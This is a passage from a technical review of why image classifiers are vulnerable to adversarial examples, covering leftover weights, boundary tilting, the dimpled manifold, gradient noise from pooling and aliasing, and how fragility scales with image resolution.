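This is good causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the starting weights and only the predicted kind of vulnerability changed. But they had first confined the digits to a subspace, whereas real images only lie close to one. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and 153 contain 95% of the variance of MNIST digits. The remaining 5% is spread thinly over the other directions, so training does change most of the weights there, but only slightly.

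### Directions learned too slowly

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) extends the account to directions in which images vary only slightly. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it must be small enough not to overshoot in the directions with the most variance, where the loss curves most sharply. Learning takes about a hundred times as many steps in a direction where the standard deviation is a tenth as large. In CIFAR-10, the 98 directions with the most variance each have, on average, roughly 500 times as much variance as each of the 2,856 directions with the least, which together hold 5% of the total, so the difference in learning speed could be very large.

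Slow learning is harmful only if separating the classes requires those directions. Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with birds and insects. Wing length varies greatly and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies little, but it separates the rest. For linear classifiers and two-layer linear networks, they proved that the loss falls quickly to a level set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance features, then falls slowly. A network can therefore reach a low loss and high accuracy long before its boundary is far from both classes. If the high-variance features separate the classes completely, training finds a robust boundary quickly.

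In the theory of Haldar and colleagues, the classifier gives too little weight to a useful feature. This differs from the leftover weights in the border-pixel example, where the classifier relies too much on useless pixels, so the slow directions are not gradient noise in the strict sense.

The theory predicts that ordinary training makes networks more robust if it continues long enough. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The loss was near zero after about 10 epochs and accuracy on clean images hardly changed afterwards, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising. It rose faster when they added KFAC, an approximate second-order method that takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flatter. The table gives approximate results under the strongest attacks for networks trained without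 adversarial training.

| Images | Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 epochs, with KFAC | 0.3 | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 epochs, with KFAC | 0.3 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 epochs, first-order method only | 8/255 | 60% |

For comparison, Haldar and colleagues quote 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at the same ε. For CIFAR-10, they quote 47% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for an ordinarily trained one.

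Vanishingly small gradients could also explain such high figures. When a network is extremely confident, the loss is so close to zero that its gradient can become too small for the computer to represent. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image counts as robust even if an adversarial example lies nearby. Longer training makes the loss still smaller, so this failure would also make measured robustness rise steadily, and a faster optimiser would speed up the rise. An attack that works without gradients, or that uses differences between class scores in place of the loss, could distinguish the two explanations. Until someone runs such an attack, the results are weak evidence that ordinary training eventually yields robust networks.

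Even if these results are correct, they do not cover most modern image classifiers. When Haldar and colleagues added batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values during training, robustness no longer improved with longer training. They attribute this to such networks converging to a different kind of boundary. If they are right, slow convergence does not explain why those networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

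The account offers a plausible reason why adversarial training works. Adversarial examples differ from natural images in directions where natural images hardly vary, so training on them adds variance there and speeds up learning. Similarly, once a border pixel is no longer zero, training can correct the leftover weight on it. Random noise also changes the border pixels, but it affects the score too little for training to adjust their weights much.

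### Boundary tilting

A classifier can also become sensitive to low-variance directions by learning them too well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), who also dispute that more pixels make a classifier more fragile, explain this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They start from a linear classifier that assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearer, so its boundary lies midway between the two averages. Tilting this boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary keeps almost every image on the same side but brings the boundary much closer to all of them.

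*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) shows that the average distance from images to the decision boundary is proportional to the cosine of the boundary's angle of tilt. In one of its examples, the images have a variance of 1 across the original boundary and one millionth in the direction of tilt. Turning the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees reduces the average distance by a factor of more than six, but accuracy barely changes because only 0.2% of images are classified differently.

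In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that seeks a wide gap between the classes, learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker had to turn the right half grey to fool it. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. With suitable regularization, the classifier barely changed, but without it, the classifier fitted all the noise images and its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noisy-looking perturbations then fooled it.

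They found the same progression with real 3s and 7s from MNIST. As they weakened the regularization, the tilt grew from 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the weights went from resembling the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 to looking like static. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. The weights never tilted into the roughly 145 directions in which these digits do not vary. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training images and contain no leftover random starting values, so the noise in them must come from overfitting.

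Haldar and colleagues advise speeding up learning in low-variance directions, but these experiments also show that doing so can reduce robustness. One can speed up this learning in a linear classifier by rescaling the data so that those directions vary as much as the others. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel in this way, the error on new digits fell to 1.2%, but a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights, and an attacker could change the classifier's answer without touching the digit. Learning low-variance directions faster increases robustness if they separate the classes cleanly, as the theory of Haldar and colleagues assumes, and reduces it if they mostly contain chance patterns in the training set.

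L2 regularization should reduce tilting as well as leftover weights. In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two strengths of weight decay, the usual way to apply this penalty. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. The perturbations needed to fool the network also became larger and more meaningful to people, though the evidence for this is a visual comparison of ten digits. These changes could have come from less overfitting or from smaller leftover weights, because the stronger setting would have shrunk any unused starting weights to less than 1% of their size, allowing for momentum in the training method, while the weaker one would have left more than 99%. Tanay and Griffin reported that weight decay seemed to help less in more nonlinear networks.

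### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the idea to curved boundaries. They picture natural images as a thin sheet in a much larger space. They propose that the decision boundary lies almost flat along this sheet, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the dogs, rather than cutting through the sheet between the two classes as one might expect. An adversarial perturbation then moves a cat image a tiny distance off the sheet, at right angles to the direction of real dogs, which would explain why the perturbation looks nothing like a dog.

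According to Shamir and colleagues, training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet and then forms the dimples. A steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet makes the dimples easier to form, because the boundary has to bend less to get each image on its correct side. In this model, the sensitivity develops because it helps the network fit the labels. Melamed and colleagues later showed that a boundary can lie close to the data for a simpler reason, which is that the weights perpendicular to the data cannot change in their setting.

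| Account | Sensitive directions | Source of the fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Those in which no training image varies | Random starting weights remain |
| Haldar and colleagues | Those near a boundary that training has not finished moving | Useful low-variance features are learned too slowly |
| Tanay and Griffin | Those with a little variance | The classifier overfits a few training images |
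| Shamir and colleagues | Those perpendicular to the sheet of natural images | A steep gradient there makes the labels easier to fit |

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Small changes to the code show which directions lie along the sheet. They used 16 of these directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. Attacks restricted to the remaining directions needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to the sheet needed much larger ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the perturbations along the sheet visibly changed the picture, for example by giving an aeroplane the colours and shorter wings of a bird.

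The contrast in appearance is striking, but the perturbations being mostly perpendicular to the sheet is weaker evidence than it seems. The sheet extends in only 16 of 784 directions, so even a random perturbation has 98% of its squared length outside it. The reconstructed sheet also only roughly approximates the real one. The average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, whereas the unrestricted attack moved images by at most 0.5.

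Shamir and colleagues also tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training and found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then levelled off, as the model predicts. But if training draws the boundary towards natural images in particular, those images should be much closer than random noise to regions of other classes. Salvatore and colleagues found that natural images were only slightly closer than noise to the region that a network confidently labels "truck". This is evidence against the model but does not refute it, because they measured the distance to a confidently labelled region rather than to the boundary.

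Shamir and colleagues' prediction about adversarial training has less support. They expect it to deepen the dimples, which would make the boundary turn more sharply between images of different classes. But the flattening that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training also occurred between pairs of test images, where the turns should be sharper.

### Adversarial examples within the data manifold

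Attacks that stay on the data manifold sometimes succeed, as the two-spheres task showed, so sensitivity outside the manifold is not the whole explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes similar results for images, from researchers who approximated the manifold with a generative network. They found that ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold but that others existed on it, and they classed those on it as plain generalisation errors. This distinction is reasonable, but it implies that leftover noise explains only some adversarial examples.

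Dimension reduction is a more direct test. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. If a classifier receives only those components, changes an attacker makes in the other directions cannot affect it. Haldar and colleagues cite two studies to argue that this does not make networks robust in practice. Their own account started from this gap between theory and practice.

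One can reply that the data manifold is curved. CIFAR-10 images vary along hundreds of directions across the dataset, but the manifold may extend in only a few dozen of them at any one image, so PCA keeps many directions that lead off the manifold. This reply works for the dimpled manifold explanation but not for the leftover-weights explanation, because training changes the weights along any direction in which other training images vary, even if that direction leads off the manifold at the image under attack.

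Removing directions works better when they are chosen according to the network. In an experiment with 784 inputs, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies the seven directions to which a network responds most strongly. Removing them from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. This concentration is consistent with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which one direction works for every image, but it is equally consistent with the seven directions being informative.

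Transfer is the hardest fact to explain with leftover weights. Two networks with independent starting weights have unrelated leftover noise, so in the border-pixel example, a perturbation that shifts one network's score by 0.8 would typically shift the other's by only 0.1. Yet perturbations aimed at one of Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks fooled the whole group almost as often as perturbations aimed at all twelve. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

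The 2013 experiment with networks A, B and C suggests that shared training data matter. B shared A's training digits, while C shared only A's layer sizes. At their original size, the perturbations made against A fooled B more than four times as often as C. This is what we would expect if the networks had overfitted the same images, as Tanay and Griffin propose. But the enlarged perturbations often fooled C too, so overfitting to particular images cannot be the whole explanation either.

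Leftover weights are also less plausible in the first layer of a convolutional network. A filter that covers 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 weights, and training applies it at every position of every image. Small patches of natural images vary at least slightly in nearly all of those 27 directions, so training should correct most of the starting weights at least partly. Leftover noise would have to come mostly from later layers, where a unit's inputs are features, some of which may never vary in training.

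## Gradient noise produced by pooling and striding

The design of a convolutional network can also add noise to the input gradient, whatever values the weights take. The network turns an image into feature maps, which are grids that each record how strongly one filter responds at every position. It shrinks these grids several times, usually halving the height and width, so that later filters cover larger parts of the image. The gradient is computed backward through the network, so it must be spread from smaller grids to larger ones. Some ways of shrinking the grids leave a pattern in the gradient that depends on the grid and not on the image.

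### The backward pass on a 4×4 patch

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block. Striding moves a filter two positions at a time, which is equivalent to computing the output at every position and then discarding every second row and column. Average-pooling takes the mean of each block. Each turns a 4×4 patch into a 2×2 one. The table shows an invented patch and the gradient that reaches it, assuming the loss rises at a rate of 1 with each of the four output values.

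| Row | Patch | Gradient with max-pooling | Gradient with striding | Gradient with average-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 3 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ |
| 2 | 6 2 1 5 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ |
| 3 | 0 1 7 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ |
| 4 | 3 8 4 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ |

Max-pooling sends a block's whole gradient to the position with the largest value, because small changes to the other values don't affect the output. Striding sends the gradient only to the positions the network keeps. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among all positions in the block.

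Real strided filters are usually wider than one position, which fills in most of the zeros. But a 3×3 filter that moves two positions at a time covers some positions once, some twice and some four times, so the gradient is still uneven, in a checkerboard-like pattern that repeats every two positions.

### Spatial frequency and aliasing

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. The gradual change from a bright sky to a dark field has a low frequency, and fine stripes have a high one. A pattern at the highest frequency a grid can hold alternates between high and low values from each position to the next. Any grid of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is.

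The striding gradient in the table is the sum of a uniform ¼ and three patterns that alternate between +¼ and −¼: horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and a checkerboard. The uniform part is the average-pooling gradient. The alternating patterns make up three quarters of the striding gradient's squared length and do not depend on what the image shows.

Discarding every second value also causes aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. Photographs of striped shirts sometimes show wavy bands for this reason. The smaller grid can only represent waves at least four original positions long, so shorter waves reappear as longer ones. The usual remedy is to blur the grid first, which average-pooling does crudely.

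An attacker can exploit aliasing by, for example, raising the four values that striding keeps by ε and lowering the other twelve by ε/3. The average brightness of the patch stays the same, but the loss rises by 4ε. With average-pooling, the same perturbation has no effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack of this kind on a simple strided system that measures horizontal changes in brightness. A fine pattern that shifted pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 drastically changed the output, although a person could not see the pattern in the image.

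### Frequencies in the gradients of real networks

Muzellec and colleagues looked for these patterns in ResNet50. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient at each layer and fitted a line to its strength as a function of frequency. A flatter line means the gradient contains more fine detail. As they traced the gradient back from the prediction to the image, fine detail jumped at each layer that shrinks the feature maps and stayed roughly stable in between. An untrained ResNet50 had almost the same profile, so the jumps do not depend on training. When they substituted average-pooling, the gradient contained clearly less fine detail, though some remained at the highest frequencies.

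They name max-pooling as the main source of the noise. The ResNet50 comparison cannot establish this, because they also replaced the strided convolutions. Their results for VGG16, an older network that shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling, are better evidence. Its gradient showed the same jumps, and average-pooling removed them. Max-pooling also produced less fine detail in the gradient when its window moved one position at a time, which keeps the grid from shrinking. Skipping positions is therefore part of the cause, along with selecting only the largest value.

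Muzellec and colleagues concluded from a prediction test that the gradient's fine detail is uninformative and can count as noise. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient, used the rest to predict the network's output for a slightly changed image, and compared the error with that of the full gradient. The error hardly grew, even when they kept only the lowest frequencies. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled entries or random noise gave larger errors. In ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, zeros and shuffled entries gave errors about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient.

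This does not settle what an attacker can exploit. Muzellec and colleagues describe the image changes only as "different values of ε", without giving their direction, and they ran no adversarial attack. Read literally, their formula adds the same ε to every pixel, so the predicted change depends only on the sum of the gradient's entries. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, does not alter that sum, so the filtered gradient would pass the test whatever the fine detail contained.

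In the 4×4 patch, a low-pass filter turns the striding gradient into a uniform ¼. If every value in the patch rises by ε, the filtered gradient correctly predicts that the loss will rise by 4ε. For the aliasing attack, it predicts no change, but the loss again rises by 4ε. An attacker picks perturbations that match the fine detail the filter removes, so a filtered gradient can be accurate for most image changes and wrong for adversarial ones. A more direct test would run FGSM with the filtered gradient and measure how much weaker the attack becomes.

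### Average-pooling makes the gradient smaller

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, average-pooling over non-overlapping blocks of *a* values divides the L2 norm of a class score's input gradient by √*a*, so a 2×2 layer halves it. Striding does not give this protection, because a filter with *k* inputs normally starts with random weights of typical size 1/√*k*, while averaging *k* values uses the smaller weight 1/*k*.

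Average-pooling hinders an attacker with a max-norm limit because of the convolution before the pooling layer. In the patch itself, averaging would make no difference to this attacker, since the L1 norm of the gradient is 4 in all three cases. But the convolution's random weights mix neighbouring gradient entries with random signs, so the typical size of the entries it passes back depends on the L2 norm of the gradient it receives. These entries are about half as large with average-pooling, so the attacker can raise the loss only about half as much. If a network shrank its feature maps to a single value by averaging alone, its vulnerability at the start of training would no longer grow with image size.

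Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then trained 20 networks with each kind of pooling on CIFAR-10, all with six convolutional layers and 2×2 downsampling after every second layer. The networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images. Those with average-pooling were the hardest to fool, but by a smaller margin than the theorem suggests. Three average-pooling steps should make the gradient about eight times smaller than three strided ones. During training, however, the gradients of the average-pooling networks grew to about ten times their starting size, while those of the strided networks did not.

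The researchers did not establish why. Plausibly, training enlarges the weights until the network's slope is steep enough to tell the classes apart. If so, pooling affects the size of a trained network's gradient much less than that of an untrained one. The comparison also cannot show whether the remaining benefit came from a cleaner gradient or a smaller one, because averaging removes the alternating patterns from the gradient and thereby shrinks it.

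### Networks without aliasing

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, measured aliasing in existing CIFAR-10 networks. They ran each strided convolution without its stride, removed the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent, and compared the result with the layer's actual output. Networks with more aliasing had lower robust accuracy. In one common architecture, the correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy ranged from −0.77 to −0.97 across four downsampling steps.

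These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because only two of the networks had ordinary training and both had a robust accuracy of zero. The correlations therefore mostly reflect the gap between those two and the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training could also reduce aliasing as a side effect. The same paper reports that aliasing rose sharply during adversarial training with FGSM when catastrophic overfitting set in, but this is also a correlation.

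Changing only the pooling in an ordinary network is a better test. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can hold, and transforms the result back. This eliminates aliasing in the shrinking steps, but the sharp cut-off leaves faint ripples around edges. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) removes these ripples by fading the frequencies out. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred feature maps before shrinking them and also changed the ReLU units, which can create new high frequencies. The table compares robust accuracy under multi-step gradient attacks with and without these changes, in networks that had no adversarial training.

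| Change | Network and images | ε | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | Preact-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 7.15% | 10.00% |
| ASAP, with gradual fading | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.07% | 0.67% |
| Blurring and modified ReLU | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 11.73% | 61.67% |
| Blurring and modified ReLU | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 5.65% |

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence, and the gains are tiny. In the ImageNet test, accuracy against single-step FGSM rose from 36% to 58%, so testing only with this weak attack would have been very misleading. Accuracy on images with ordinary defects, such as bad weather or poor camera quality, rose from 41% to 51%. Aliasing does harm these networks, but removing it barely protects them against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, ASAP raised accuracy under attack by two to three percentage points in three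 architectures and lowered it slightly in a fourth.

The gain at 2/255 is much larger, but it is hard to attribute to pooling. The modified ReLU shifts its inputs so that at least 60% of them pass through unchanged, which both reduces aliasing and makes the network more linear. In ResNet-50, blurring without this change was much less effective. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.6% to 87.4%, and the researchers tried only gradient-based attacks. At 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same study kept 42% accuracy.

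The FrequencyLowCut paper attributes the remaining vulnerability to the "very high dimensional decision spaces" of convolutional networks, but Grabinski and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their method helped far more when combined with FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, it prevented catastrophic overfitting and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0% to 36.7%, while conventional blurring before pooling reached only 0.06%. Aliasing therefore seems to matter more to the success of fast adversarial training than to the fragility of ordinary networks.

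### Shattered gradients

Gradients can vary irregularly from one input to another, as well as from one pixel to another. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients resembled white noise, with no visible relation between those at neighbouring inputs.

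They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The gradient is a sum over paths through active units, and only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. For 24 layers, the correlation is about 0.00000006. Residual networks (ResNets) add each block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route back. With batch normalization, the gradient correlation in ResNets falls only as 1/√L, to about 0.2 for 24 layers.

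Gradient shattering is a poor explanation of adversarial examples. Balduzzi and colleagues were trying to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. A gradient that changes erratically between inputs would also make a single gradient step less reliable for the attacker. ResNets largely avoid shattering, yet attackers fool them almost every time.

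### Vulnerability without pooling noise

If noise from pooling were the main cause of adversarial examples, perturbations should consist mostly of fine, high-frequency patterns. Grabinski and colleagues found that the perturbations AutoAttack produced against ordinary networks could lie at low, middle or high frequencies, depending on the network and how it was trained. They also found that perturbations against adversarially trained networks lay mostly at low frequencies.

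Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's control experiment is stronger evidence, because it stopped the attacker from using the finest patterns. They blurred the input to a ResNet-50 by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in each direction. This removes any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, since 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 12% to 30% at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 it was 0.03%, because the attacker still had enough coarser patterns to use.

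High-frequency perturbations can have causes other than pooling and striding. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, trace them to convolution with small filters. If so, changing the pooling would leave some of these perturbations in place.

Networks without pooling are also easy to fool. The linear digit classifiers of 2013 and 2014, for example, had neither pooling nor striding. Vision transformers have no max-pooling, and they cut an image into square patches and feed every pixel into the network exactly once. Muzellec and colleagues made pictures of what a network relies on, and found that filtering the gradient improved these pictures less for a transformer than for convolutional networks. They attributed the difference to the transformer's smoother gradients. But ordinary transformers are still vulnerable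 to gradient attacks such as PGD.

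## Does a classifier become more fragile as images gain pixels?

Linear classifiers, vision transformers and convolutional networks have very different designs, but all take hundreds or thousands of input values. If having many inputs makes them fragile, adding pixels to an image should make it easier to attack. This happens in most experiments on ordinary networks. The cause is harder to establish, because adding pixels also changes the size of the weights and sometimes the information in the image.

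### The objection that the score grows too

In Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, an attacker who changes each of n pixels by ε can shift a linear score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. Tanay and Griffin object that this ignores the score itself. If pixels and weights keep their typical sizes as the image grows, the score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of shift to score stays the same. Replacing each pixel with four copies, for example, enlarges an image without adding information. A classifier that gives each copy a quarter of the original weight computes the same score as before, and an attacker who moves every pixel by ε shifts it by the same amount as before.

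They tested this with a linear SVM that separates 3s from 7s, using MNIST digits at their original size and enlarged by interpolation. They added slight random noise to every pixel at both sizes to make the images more varied. The table gives the perturbation that made the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong.

| Image size | Input dimension n | Error on unaltered digits | L2 norm of perturbation | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
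|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 2.7% | 4.6 | 0.164 |
| 200×200 | 40,000 | 2.7% | 31 | 0.155 |

With 51 times as many pixels, the required change per pixel fell by only about 6%, so extra pixels do not always make a linear classifier more fragile. But Tanay and Griffin had regularized this classifier beyond the level that gives the lowest error, so it had very little gradient noise for the extra pixels to multiply.

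### Random weights shrink too slowly

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the random weights a neural network starts with behave differently. A unit with n inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the random weights had the same typical size for every n, the sum would typically grow in proportion to √n, and the signal would become too large after a few layers. Designers therefore give the starting weights a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which keeps the typical size of the sum the same for every n.

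The average absolute weight is then also proportional to 1/√n. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by an amount proportional to

ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction of growth in proportion to n.

The same law holds for deep ReLU networks at the start of training. The gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of h₁, h₂, … and h_L units, there are h₁ × h₂ × … × h_L such paths. The usual starting weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and a ReLU unit blocks its signal about half the time. Each unit on a path therefore contributes a factor of 1 over its number of inputs to the expected squared product. These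 numbers of inputs are n for the first hidden layer, h₁ for the second, and so on. Different paths have uncorrelated contributions, so the expected squared gradient entry is

(h₁ × h₂ × … × h_L) × 1/(n × h₁ × h₂ × … × h_L) = 1/n

The layer widths cancel, leaving only n, so a typical gradient entry has size 1/√n and the L1 norm of the gradient is proportional to √n, however deep or wide the network is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same for convolutional networks, with or without striding, but their theorems do not cover residual networks.

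The choice of norm does not affect the law if the permitted change per pixel stays the same. The L2 norm of a class score's gradient does not depend on n, but an L2 limit that allows the same change per pixel grows in proportion to √n.

Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply to random weights. It holds for informative weights, which are correlated with the picture, so adding pixels raises the score as much as it raises the shift an attacker can cause. With random weights, the contributions of an ordinary picture's pixels mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size while the attacker's shift grows.

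Fragility would stop growing if the starting weights shrank as fast as 1/n. Melamed and colleagues shrink them this fast, but only in the first layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that reducing them throughout a deep network weakens the signal so much that training becomes impossible.

### The same picture at two sizes

A linear classifier with both informative and random weights shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 256 by 256 pixels, so that every original value appears 64 times. Suppose also that the absolute values of the informative weights add to 100 and the random weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The table gives the worst-case shift in the score at ε = 8/255 for each kind of weight separately.

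| | 32×32 | 256×256 |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension n | 3,072 | 196,608 |
| Sum of absolute informative weights | 100 | 100 |
| Shift from informative weights | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Sum of absolute random weights | 44 | 354 |
| Shift from random weights | 1.4 | 11 |

Each pixel's 64 copies split its informative weight, so the sum of the informative weights does not change. The average absolute value of a random weight is about 0.8/√n, so the absolute values of n random weights add up to about 0.8√n, which is eight times as much for the enlarged picture. If every weight is the sum of an informative part and a random part, and the informative parts all have the same absolute value, the total shift rises from about 3.2 to 11.4.

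The random weights affect the scores of unaltered pictures no more at the larger size than at the smaller one. The 64 copies of a value are equal, so only the sum of their random weights affects the score. That sum has a standard deviation of 8/√196,608, or 1/√3,072, the same as a single random weight in the small classifier. The attacker does better at the larger size because they can change each copy separately.

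Ordinary gradient descent would not remove this weakness, because it preserves the random differences between the weights of identical pixels. The enlarged pictures vary in at most 3,072 of their 196,608 dimensions. In this model, high dimensionality makes the classifier more fragile by amplifying the random noise in its weights. Without that noise, the classifier would be as robust on the enlarged pictures as on the small ones.

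### Pictures enlarged by copying pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran this experiment with trained convolutional networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size and each strength of adversarial training with PGD. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. For larger images, they spread out the filters so each still covered about the same part of the picture.

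The attacker could change each value by at most 0.08% of the brightness range, or a fifth of a grey level. Without adversarial training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √n, and the networks became correspondingly easier to fool, although their accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every image size. The √n law, which the researchers had proved only for untrained networks, therefore also held for these trained ones.

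As the researchers strengthened the adversarial training, the networks' vulnerability depended less on image size, and eventually not at all. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed at first, but had begun to fall by the time the dependence was nearly gone. For a given accuracy, the most robust networks were about equally robust at all four sizes, as if they first reduced each image to its original 32 by 32 pixels.

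This is good evidence that a large n alone does not make a network more fragile, since the adversarially trained networks received as many inputs as the ordinary ones. It also suggests that gradient noise caused the extra fragility. Differences between copies of one pixel contain no information about the class, so any response to them is noise. The extra fragility could instead have come from greater sensitivity to the original 3,072 values, but the task did not require that.

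During training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient fell on training images and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training. On test images, it rose and stayed proportional to √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return to what they were before training, which is close to the leftover-weights account. But the loss gradient also shrinks whenever a network gives the correct class a probability near 1, as it usually does on its training images. The class scores could still be as sensitive to pixel changes on training images as on test images, so comparing score gradients would be more convincing.

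Longer training made the networks more vulnerable. On the 256-pixel images, the test error kept falling throughout training, but with little or no adversarial training, the test loss began to rise after about 40 epochs, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping at the lowest test loss gave slightly less accurate but much less vulnerable networks. Haldar and colleagues found that longer training reduced vulnerability, but only in networks without batch normalization, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used networks with it.

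Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits in the same way, to 56 and 112 pixels a side. With ordinary training, a perturbation of a given L2 norm was far more likely to fool the classifiers for enlarged digits. The √n law predicts no change in the required L2 norm, so fragility grew faster than the law implies. One possible reason is that the researchers adapted only the fully connected layer to the new sizes, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of the digit.

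After adversarial training, the L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the side of the image doubled. The change per pixel therefore stayed the same, as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about enlarged digits predicts for the best possible classifier. They attributed the extra fragility of the ordinary classifiers to the weakness of the training process. In both experiments, adversarial training could undo the harm from copied pixels.

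### Pictures with real detail

A high-resolution photograph contains detail that a smaller version lacks, and this detail may help a classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 12 broad classes, at 256 by 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before, but adversarial training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones. Shrinking a photograph leaves an attacker fewer pixels to change, but it also removes information that a well-trained network can use to resist the attack.

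Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found a similar advantage. They adversarially trained networks on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels with a max-norm limit of 4/255. The networks' robust accuracy rose when they were tested at a higher resolution with the same limit. Singh and colleagues call this surprising because a fixed limit per pixel gives the attacker more power in a larger image. The higher resolution may have helped the networks recognise the objects by enough to outweigh the attacker's gain.

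### How many directions the attacker needs

Another way to study dimension is to keep the network and image size fixed and limit how many directions the attacker can use. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, did this for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They drew k random directions for each image and let PGD change the image only in those directions. In some tests the directions were individual input values, and in others random combinations of them.

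Success depended on k and ε only through a single number. With a max-norm limit, where the directions were individual values, this number was

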